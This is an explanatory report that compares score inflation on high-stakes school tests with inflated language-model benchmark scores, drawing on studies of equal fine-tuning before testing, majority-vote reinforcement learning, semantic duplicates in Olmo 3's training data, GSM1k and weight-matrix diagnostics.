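Reallocation can have either effect because a test covers only part of a subject. If a teacher takes time from geometry to teach fractions, her pupils get better at fractions. But their scores will be too high as a measure of mathematics, because the test doesn't cover the geometry they have lost. If she had taken the time from something unimportant, the scores would be less misleading. In Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), Koretz made the related point that a test can be worth teaching to and still give an inflated picture of achievement.

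*Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) concludes that policymakers cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent score inflation. Alignment means bringing teaching and tests into line with a published set of standards. Many people thought it would protect against inflation because nobody should object to teaching what the state has decided pupils need to know. Education Week (2008) quotes Koretz's story of a school principal who angrily dismissed worries about teaching to the test. Koretz argues that alignment is a form of reallocation, because teachers make room for the tested material by dropping other material that may also be important.

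Coaching focuses on details of the test that have little to do with the subject. Some coaching is useful. A pupil who has never seen a multiple-choice answer sheet may lose marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and a short practice session will make her score more accurate. But suppose an exam tests Pythagoras's theorem only with triangles whose sides are in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. A teacher can have pupils memorise those two ratios, and they will answer the questions correctly without being able to find the third side of any other right-angled triangle.

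That shortcut works only because the questions are predictable. TAAS questions were predictable because Texas released them after each sitting and used similar questions, terms and graphics the next year. In *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era* (2014), Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak looked for the effects of predictability in results for individual questions on three states' mathematics and English tests. A few of the states' standards accounted for a large share of the marks, while others were consistently left out. Pupils did better on questions about the standards that had carried more marks in earlier years.

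Jennings and Bearak took this as a sign that teachers had aimed their lessons at the predictable topics. The evidence is indirect, because examiners may return most often to topics that any teacher would stress. But it fits the other studies and supports Hughes's advice to sample a subject unpredictably. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), from the field's standard handbook, warns that evidence that a test worked well when little depended on the results is not enough once a lot depends on them.

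AI developers have rough equivalents of most of these responses. Training a model on a wider range of mathematics resembles teaching more, and filling its training data with imitations of one benchmark resembles reallocation or coaching. However, a school day has a fixed length, so time spent on one topic must come from another, while a developer can often add practice questions without removing anything. In that case, the model may improve on one benchmark without getting worse elsewhere.

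### When two tests measure different things

A common objection to these studies is that the two tests may cover different material. A state test follows the state's curriculum, while NAEP follows a framework that a national panel agreed on. If teachers in Texas teach the Texas curriculum well, their pupils should improve more on TAAS than on NAEP even if no one games the test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* raises this objection to the Texas study and contrasts that study with another from RAND, in which David Grissmer and colleagues had praised the state's NAEP results the same year. The policy analyst Kevin Carey likewise called such gaps a mismatch of standards.

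Koretz accepts part of this. In *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) write that even meaningful gains will usually carry over only partly, because the two tests support different conclusions. They consider a simple comparison of trends useful only when the gap is very large. In the Texas calculation, where 31% of the gain appeared on NAEP, some of the other 69% may therefore be real learning of things that NAEP does not test, rather than inflation.

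How much this objection matters depends on the claim. If Texas had said only that pupils now knew more of the Texas reading curriculum, flat NAEP scores would be weak evidence against that claim. But parents and politicians mostly wanted to know whether children read better, and as Klein and colleagues point out, reading in Texas can hardly be very different from reading elsewhere. The objection is also weaker against the 1991 study, because the district itself had used the second test to measure mathematics only four years before, and its format resembled that of the new test.

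In the 1991 district, at least, narrow teaching seems a better explanation than cheating for the gap between tests. If teachers there had leaked the questions or altered the answers, their pupils should have done noticeably worse on the parallel form, and they didn't. Phelps attributes the Lake Wobegon effect to cheating by educators, which certainly happened in some places and would also produce a gap.

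### Evidence of real gains

Researchers can avoid the problem of matching two tests by looking only at whether scores on the low-stakes test rose. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob did this in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). No Child Left Behind, a 2002 federal law, required every state to test pupils regularly and hold schools accountable for the results. Some states already had such a system, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared NAEP trends in those states with trends in states where accountability was new.

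They found that the law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP. They also found signs of improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, especially among disadvantaged groups, but none in reading. Schools had little reason to prepare for NAEP, so the mathematics gains are hard to dismiss as inflation. High-stakes testing can evidently produce some real learning, although scores on the high-stakes tests themselves may rise much more.

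The most recent evidence suggests that the gap persists but has shrunk. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared changes on state tests and NAEP in reading and mathematics between 2009 and 2024. They excluded the pandemic years and periods when a state had changed its test. Over a typical two-year period, state tests showed a change about 0.05 standard deviations more favourable than NAEP did, roughly half the gap found in earlier studies of selected states. The authors say the gap could reflect either inflation or a closer match between state tests and what schools teach.

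Their figures also show that the second test can be imprecise. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and the typical error in a state's two-year change is about 0.045 standard deviations. If the error was similar in the 1990s, the net NAEP gain of 0.08 in the Texas calculation was less than twice the error, and the true transfer could have been far from 31%.

State test results give some information about NAEP results. In the data since 2015, a state whose own test rose by 0.10 standard deviations more than average could expect its NAEP score to rise only about 0.02 more than average. But state tests cover nearly every pupil, so reardon and colleagues could use this relationship to estimate the true change on NAEP with a typical error of 0.025, which is smaller than the error in NAEP's own results. An inflated score can therefore be informative if someone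 has used a second test to find out how much to discount it.

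## Multiple-choice benchmarks when every model gets the same preparation

Researchers who study school tests can look for a second test that teachers had no reason to prepare for. This is harder with language models, because developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell which tests a model has practised for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same extra practice for a benchmark before comparing scores. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal.

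### Older and newer base models

The researchers tested 56 base models, which had gone through pretraining but not post-training. The oldest dates from March 2021 and the newest from June 2024, so developers have long since replaced them. The two main benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions.

They divided the models at November 2023 because developers began reporting around then that they used practices that bring pretraining closer to benchmarks. Qwen's developers, for example, added instructions and responses to the pretraining data, while the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixture partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Moving the dividing line by a few months did not change the findings.

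A newer model may also score higher simply because its developer used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers estimated the arithmetic operations in each model's pretraining as six times its number of parameters (its weights) times its number of training tokens. The version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations by this estimate. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³, which is nearly as many. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

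A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Models below the compute threshold c only guess, and α is how fast accuracy rises with compute above c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. ε is noise.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models and fitted the equation again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. In a further experiment they fine-tuned a copy of each older model and compared the copies with the originals. The table gives each gap in percentage points, taken from the conference paper by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

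| Comparison at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The half-point gaps are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning helped the older models much more than the newer ones, as expected if the newer ones had already practised. The copies experiment supports this explanation, because adding only practice produced a lead of about the right size.

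Models trained with more compute still did better after fine-tuning, and the equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%. The convergence in scores was therefore not caused by every model reaching the top of the scale. The fine-tuning settings also did not seem to favour the older models. When the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' settings unchanged, the gap on MMLU was still only half a point.

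The evidence that newer models had practised more is indirect, because nobody outside the companies could inspect most of the training data. The causal argument also assumes that practice after pretraining has about the same effect as practice during it, and that all the models ended up with enough practice that more would make little difference.

Even if those assumptions hold, the newer models' lead was real for anyone who used the models as released. But the result undermines the claim that developers had become much better at turning compute into ability. After the adjustment, the apparent improvement in the best scores at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Newer models still had a practical advantage, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 closely matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run.

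### Knowledge and the question format

MMLU gives a model a question with four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to pick one. Some other benchmarks use *cloze* scoring, in which the model is given only the question and the scoring program checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", cloze scoring only requires the model to give "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" or the other options. The multiple-choice version also requires it to match Canberra to the right letter. A model may therefore favour the right answer under cloze scoring but get the multiple-choice question wrong, and small models are especially prone to choosing A.

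Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this difference to find out what the newer models were better at. ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by the cloze method, and newer models had no significant lead on them. When the researchers rewrote both benchmarks in MMLU's format, the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it by the cloze method.

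Practice with multiple-choice questions explains both results, but memorising the test questions would not easily explain them. A model that had memorised MMLU's answers should probably have kept some advantage when the scoring changed, and memorising ARC would not explain a lead that appeared only in a different format.

The cloze version of MMLU has the same questions in another format, which makes it a nearly ideal parallel test. Little or none of the newer models' lead carried over to it, so the extra practice seems to have changed the models' method of answering MMLU questions much more than their knowledge.

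The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because the benchmark has no multiple-choice format to remove, and a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of worked problems could learn some mathematics as well as how to lay out an answer. The older models may have caught up by learning from fine-tuning what the newer ones had learned in pretraining. In that case, the 19-point lead was partly a difference in capability, but a modest amount of training could remove it.

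Lack of practice can also make small models look incapable. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if models show no sign of it below a certain scale and improve quickly above it. The older models began to do better than guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of the 410-million-parameter one. The smaller models evidently had some relevant knowledge that the original test did not detect.

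### Whether benchmarks agree on the best model

If unequal practice distorts scores, equal practice should make different benchmarks rank models more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

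They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 before the extra practice to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, τ rose from 0.55, only slightly above average, to 0.84.

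Fine-tuning might impose its own order on the models, making the rankings agree without reflecting anything about the models themselves. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in pretraining. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning was close to the benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78). This is good evidence that fine-tuning revealed an existing difference between the models. The agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51) for models that had already gone through post-training, as expected, since post-training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

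Zhang and colleagues measured what they call a model's *potential*, as distinct from its performance as released. Potential should matter to a hospital choosing a model to fine-tune on its own records, whereas someone who uses a finished chatbot gets the released performance.

The consistent rankings may also be weaker evidence about particular skills than they seem. After equal practice, benchmarks from different fields ranked the models almost as similarly as benchmarks from the same field did, and a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of this factor may be scale, since the largest model had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Leaving out awkward benchmarks also makes agreement easier to get, and the researchers dropped six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

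### Practice without an answer key

Fine-tuning every model on the same data requires suitable data, which many benchmarks lack. The choice of data can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

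Their alternative is to use reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, with almost no correct answers supplied. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then writes 32 responses to each benchmark question, and training rewards those that give the most common answer. If 14 of the 32 responses give the answer 22, and no other answer is as common, training rewards those 14 even if 22 is wrong.

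The model practises on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. To check whether the gains were specific to the practised questions, the researchers trained the model on half of MATH500 and tested it on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a family of base models for mathematics, and to versions that other teams had trained further to reason. Those teams reported that their versions of the 7-billion-parameter model beat the original by about 27 points on average. After all the models had the same practice, the lead almost vanished. The gap shrank more for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 49 points to six. Its reported score on MATH500 was 0.6%, against 50.0% for a version trained further with reinforcement learning. After practice, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%.

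The size of the change is somewhat uncertain because the "before" scores come from other papers and the "after" scores from the researchers' own tests. The researchers also limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that had learned to reason at greater length. Neither problem affects the finding that the base models improved greatly with almost no information about the right answers.

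One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept its lead after every model had practised. Its developers had trained it on the responses of a much stronger model, a process called *distillation*. Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation can add reasoning ability that practising the task does not.

Majority voting can also go badly wrong. When the researchers skipped the initial question with a known answer on a medical diagnosis benchmark, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. This easily made its answers match each other, but it scored 25%. With both stages, the method raised another small model, MedGemma, from 69.4% to 86% on the same benchmark.

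### New capability or elicitation

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives a model new capability or mainly brings out what the base model could already do (*elicitation*). Majority voting helps test this because it rewards a model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If a base model trained this way nearly matches one trained on thousands of correct answers, those answers probably did not teach the second model much new mathematics.

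Yue and colleagues (2025) had already argued for elicitation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In Wang and Heckel's summary, their view is that the training improves how a model samples its answers but introduces no new patterns of reasoning. Their main evidence was a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of independent attempts, then

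pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models did better when given enough attempts. The training seemed to make the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, but less able to solve some problems that the base models solved only rarely.

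With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A correct final number is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning when a model gets many attempts.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH500 score by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points for rewarding correct answers. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so it must have brought out something already in the model. Shao and colleagues pointed to the model's tendency to work through problems in code, which increased during training. Random rewards did little to improve Llama and OLMo models, so the result may reflect how Qwen's developers had trained it.

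Wu and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They found that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH500 problems when given only the opening, a sign that the problems had been in the pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training produced steady improvement only when the rewards were correct. If they are right, training raised MATH500 scores partly by drawing out memorized material, and results from Qwen2.5 models are a poor basis for general claims.

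The best evidence for new capability comes from longer training on more varied tasks. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were clearest on tasks the starting model did badly on, where there was more room for improvement.

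Majority voting also appears to have limits. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained this way on 40 competition problems improved both on those problems and on a different competition. When the training used about 17,000 problems, performance rose and then fell. Training based only on agreement among a model's own answers can make the model more consistent, but it cannot correct errors that the model makes consistently.

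Both effects seem to occur. Short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing ability more reliable, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can add to it. These experiments used small open models, so they do not establish the balance between the two effects in the largest commercial systems. Greater reliability is also a real improvement for most users, because someone who asks a question once, and could not pick the right answer out of 256, is much better off with a model that usually gets it right.

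### A test for optimisation across many benchmarks

If developers train heavily for the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for this difference and found little sign of it. Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It predicts each score as

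score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They restricted the comparison to benchmarks from 2024 or later because those that weren't optimized-for tended to be newer and harder. That left nine optimized-for benchmarks to compare with ten others. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, always including one benchmark in both so that the estimates would share a scale.

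Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the advertised benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals roughly two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random. These random splits produced differences this large fairly often, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37 depending on the shared benchmark.

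This is weak evidence against optimisation, because 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The method could also miss a large effect if training for a benchmark raised every model's effective capability on it by the same amount. The equation depends only on C − D, so the scores would be the same as if the models had not changed and the benchmark had been easier. The comparison can therefore detect optimisation only to the extent that some models benefit more than others.

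The definition of "optimized-for" is another difficulty, because a developer can train for a benchmark without reporting a score on it, or report a score on one it never targeted. Practice can also help on benchmarks that nobody had in mind. The lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found came largely from skill with a type of task, and a model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions will do better on an obscure multiple-choice benchmark too. Ho and colleagues would then find similar capability on both groups of benchmarks, even though practice had raised the scores on both.

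The two studies also compare different things. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models that had probably received very different amounts of practice, including some from 2021 and 2022. Ho and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks, using mostly later models whose developers may all have adopted similar training. Newer base models can therefore have a large advantage over older ones even if the average difference between advertised and unadvertised benchmarks is small.

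An average can also hide specialisation by individual developers. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted there. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had optimised for different kinds of work.

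## Training on reworded or imitated test questions

Ho and colleagues had to guess which benchmarks developers had trained for. Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers can search them for test questions and then train copies of the model to see what effect such questions have. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports a search for semantic duplicates of test items and experiments on how far the gains from training on them extend.

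### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The search covered four benchmarks. MBPP consists of short Python tasks for beginners, and CodeForces consists of competitive programming problems. MuSR contains long murder mysteries in which the model must work out which of two suspects is guilty. ZebraLogic contains grid puzzles in which the model must use a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house.

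Nobody could read all the training data, so the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to texts with similar content. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and selected the training examples closest to each test item. For the two programming benchmarks, a language model then judged whether each selected example duplicated the test item.

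The study counts a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. One MBPP task is to write a function for the volume of a sphere, and the search matched it to a one-line function in C. The C function is wrong, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, but the judge had instructions to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The judge's errors alone don't seem to explain the MBPP result. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge counted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates, and at that rate 100 unrelated candidates would yield at least one false duplicate for 99% of tasks. But a stronger model rechecked the pairs the judge had flagged, and about 40% of the closest MBPP candidates were duplicates, far above the error rate. The judge also missed some real duplicates,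 and the search left out most of the pretraining data, so the CodeForces figure is probably too low.

Most of the duplicates were related problems rather than rewordings. In a large sample that the researchers sorted by type, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs were different problems that the same algorithm solves. In another 23% of the MBPP pairs, the training example was a more general version of the test task. Only 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs were paraphrases in the same language. By this standard, an introductory programming course would contain duplicates of many MBPP tasks, so the 100% figure probably reflects how basic the tasks are as much as any carelessness with the data.

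Standard filters, which look for matching runs of text, would have removed few of these duplicates. The researchers ran several developers' published filters on the pairs they had found. The best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team had already tried to filter out test items, so the same filters would presumably catch more in raw data.

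The search found nothing resembling MuSR, but the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items. The Olmo team has since corrected this. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. The researchers think the copies probably caused the rise, but the model was also being trained on other tasks, so the cause is uncertain.

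### Practising half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers split MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on versions of the items in one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves. Memorising answers should raise scores only on the practised half, while learning to handle that type of question should raise them on both. The researchers also tested the model on a control benchmark from a related field.

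The model trained on exact copies of the test items in some runs and on semantic duplicates in others. For MuSR, the researchers generated new stories from the same underlying facts, sometimes changing details that did not affect who was guilty. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they had Claude write different Python solutions to the same tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

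| Training data | Before | After, practised half | After, other half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, retold stories | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
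| MBPP, new solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

Training on half of the MuSR mysteries, either as exact copies or as retold stories, raised accuracy by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had never seen. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on the unseen half. But accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a control benchmark of harder detective puzzles, so the generalisation looks shallow.

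The flat TrueDetective score is only weak evidence that the improvement was limited to MuSR, though. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective before the training, and random guessing would score about 24%. If the puzzles were far too hard for it, the model could have become considerably better at reasoning about evidence without solving many more of them. The experiment does show that the model learned something general about MuSR's mysteries.

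The training examples also came with step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that scores 91.6% on MuSR. Olmo 3 reached about 87% with these solutions and about 82% with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%, so it ended up slightly below its teacher in both cases. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning how the teacher works through a mystery, which fits Wang and Heckel's suggestion that distillation can add reasoning ability.

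The results on ZebraLogic were different. Training on exact copies helped on both halves, but reworded puzzles made little difference, and combining rewording, shuffling and substitution lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too unlike the originals. The result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test items, including many in the supposedly unseen half. The control, ARC-Challenge, was also a poor match because it consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

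On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the practised half and hardly at all on the other half, as one would expect if the model had memorised answers. Training on new solutions to the same tasks helped less on the practised half but more on the other. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%. If this gain is real, it is not shallow in the researchers' sense, because it occurred on a related benchmark.

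The HumanEval gain was larger than the 7-point gain on the other half of MBPP, which is odd if HumanEval was less similar to the training data. Chance may explain some of the difference. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the HumanEval gain is about 2.2 standard errors and the MBPP gain is about 1.5. Both benchmarks also require a short Python function that passes a set of tests, so the model may have become better at programming, or at writing functions in the form these benchmarks require.

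Thankaraj and colleagues proposed an Inflation Score, which compares these cases by measuring how much the gap between a model's scores on a benchmark and its control grows after training. With retold stories, the gap on the unpractised half of MuSR grew from 37.7 to 56.9 points, an inflation of 19.2. On MBPP, the Inflation Score was −4.5 because the model improved more on the control than on the benchmark. The MuSR figure would be convincing only if the control were one on which the model could show improvement.

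### Duplicates as a small part of the training

Accidental duplication is much less concentrated than fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates, so the researchers ran a further trial in which duplicates were a small part of an ordinary mixture. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, and they applied this rate to MuSR. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data with retold mysteries, four for each of the 125 test items in the practised half. A separate run used exact copies instead.

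They trained three base models this way, with ten passes through the data. The table shows accuracy on the half of MuSR not used in training.

| Model | Before | Ordinary data only | With retold mysteries | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on retold mysteries raised the scores of all three models by 10 or 11 points. After training on exact copies, Qwen3.5 answered 100% of the practised half correctly and 75% of the other half. After training on retold mysteries, it answered 77.6% of the practised half correctly and 74.7% of the other half. Both kinds of data taught it to handle new mysteries, and the exact copies also taught it the answers to the ones it had practised on.

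The Olmo 3 result is less certain. After five passes, the model's scores with and without retold mysteries were almost the same. The gap appeared later, partly because the score with ordinary data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Measured against 57.4%, the final gain from retold mysteries is 5 points instead of 11. The two Qwen models do not have this problem, because their scores with ordinary data kept rising.

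The contamination rate is also realistic only in a limited sense. It comes from MBPP, a benchmark of common, basic tasks, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR. A benchmark of unusual puzzles may have far fewer duplicates than MBPP, unless developers generate imitations on purpose. Because 5% of the examples were murder mysteries, the trial arguably provides better evidence about that kind of deliberate practice than about accidental leakage.

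### New problems and new settings in school arithmetic

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested for memorisation in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They compared scores on GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, with scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for solutions with the same number of steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

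Three checks suggest that GSM1k's problems are similar to GSM8K's. People who tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so a lower score on GSM1k is unlikely to mean that its problems are harder. Two models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both.

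Some models scored as much as 8% lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8K. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the questions. But even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

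Stronger models might have avoided the drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because they could solve the problems even without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developers are unlikely to have filtered the data carefully for only their largest model.

Like the parallel form that Koretz and colleagues gave to pupils in an unnamed district, GSM1k can reveal memorised answers but not practice with the same kinds of question. The strongest models' small drops in score on GSM1k are therefore compatible with the large effect of practice on GSM8K scores that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

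Rewording published questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it detects less of the effect of training on the originals. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, trained four models on the exact wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Compared with questions they had left out, accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions. It rose by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing each original with its paraphrase would detect only the remaining 6 points, or about a quarter of the effect, although the estimate is uncertain.

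Opoku and Banahene's paraphrases keep the numbers and the answer, so a model that has learned to answer 22 to the question about the baker's rolls can still recognise the question when it is reworded. They also audited five open models with paraphrases and found no sign that the models had been trained on the test questions. Given the experiment with planted questions, this result does not rule out substantial contamination.

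Thankaraj and colleagues moved further from the original wording. They introduced Factory-GSM, which changes the setting of GSM8K problems but keeps the structure of the solution. In an invented example, the baker's problem might become one about a factory that makes 48 bolts, ships three quarters of them, and then makes 10 more. Anyone who can solve one version should be able to solve the other.

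Thankaraj and colleagues trained models of several sizes on either synthetic imitations of a benchmark or its actual test questions, and found that the imitations could inflate scores as much as the real questions did. The models trained on imitations did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark. An audit of 46 open-weight models found similar patterns, although an audit cannot control what developers trained their models on.

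These results make it harder to trust a score just because the test questions were absent from the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes benchmaxxing from "benchleaking", in which test examples enter the training data and a model may later reproduce them word for word. The distinction helps in working out what a developer did, but both can affect a score in similar ways.

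Imitations are hard to detect because they need not be close to any single test question. Thankaraj and colleagues had more success comparing gradients, which describe how an example would change the model's weights during training, than comparing embeddings. Two problems may look different and still push the weights in much the same direction. Comparing gradients was still imperfect, and it requires access to the model's weights and the training examples.

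### Looking for traces in the weights

The studies so far judge a model by its answers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, examined the weights themselves to see whether narrow training data leave a mark. They trained a small language model, with about 0.6 billion parameters, from scratch under four conditions:

- The baseline model trained on varied data throughout.
- For the repetition model, the researchers kept a tenth of the data from the first half of training and repeated each example ten times.
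- For the simplification model, they had another model rewrite the first half in commoner words and simpler sentences, with all code converted to JavaScript.
- The learning-rate model used the baseline's data, but its learning rate stayed high throughout.

The repetition and simplification models both returned to the varied data for the second half of training.

For each weight matrix in a network, the researchers calculated an exponent, α, that summarises how the matrix's strength is spread across different directions. Users of this measure commonly treat values between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training. At the end, 78.6% of the baseline model's matrices were in this range, compared with 81.3% for the repetition model and 77.2% for the simplification model. Zou and colleagues conclude that a model can recover from repetition, but that a loss of variety has longer-lasting effects.

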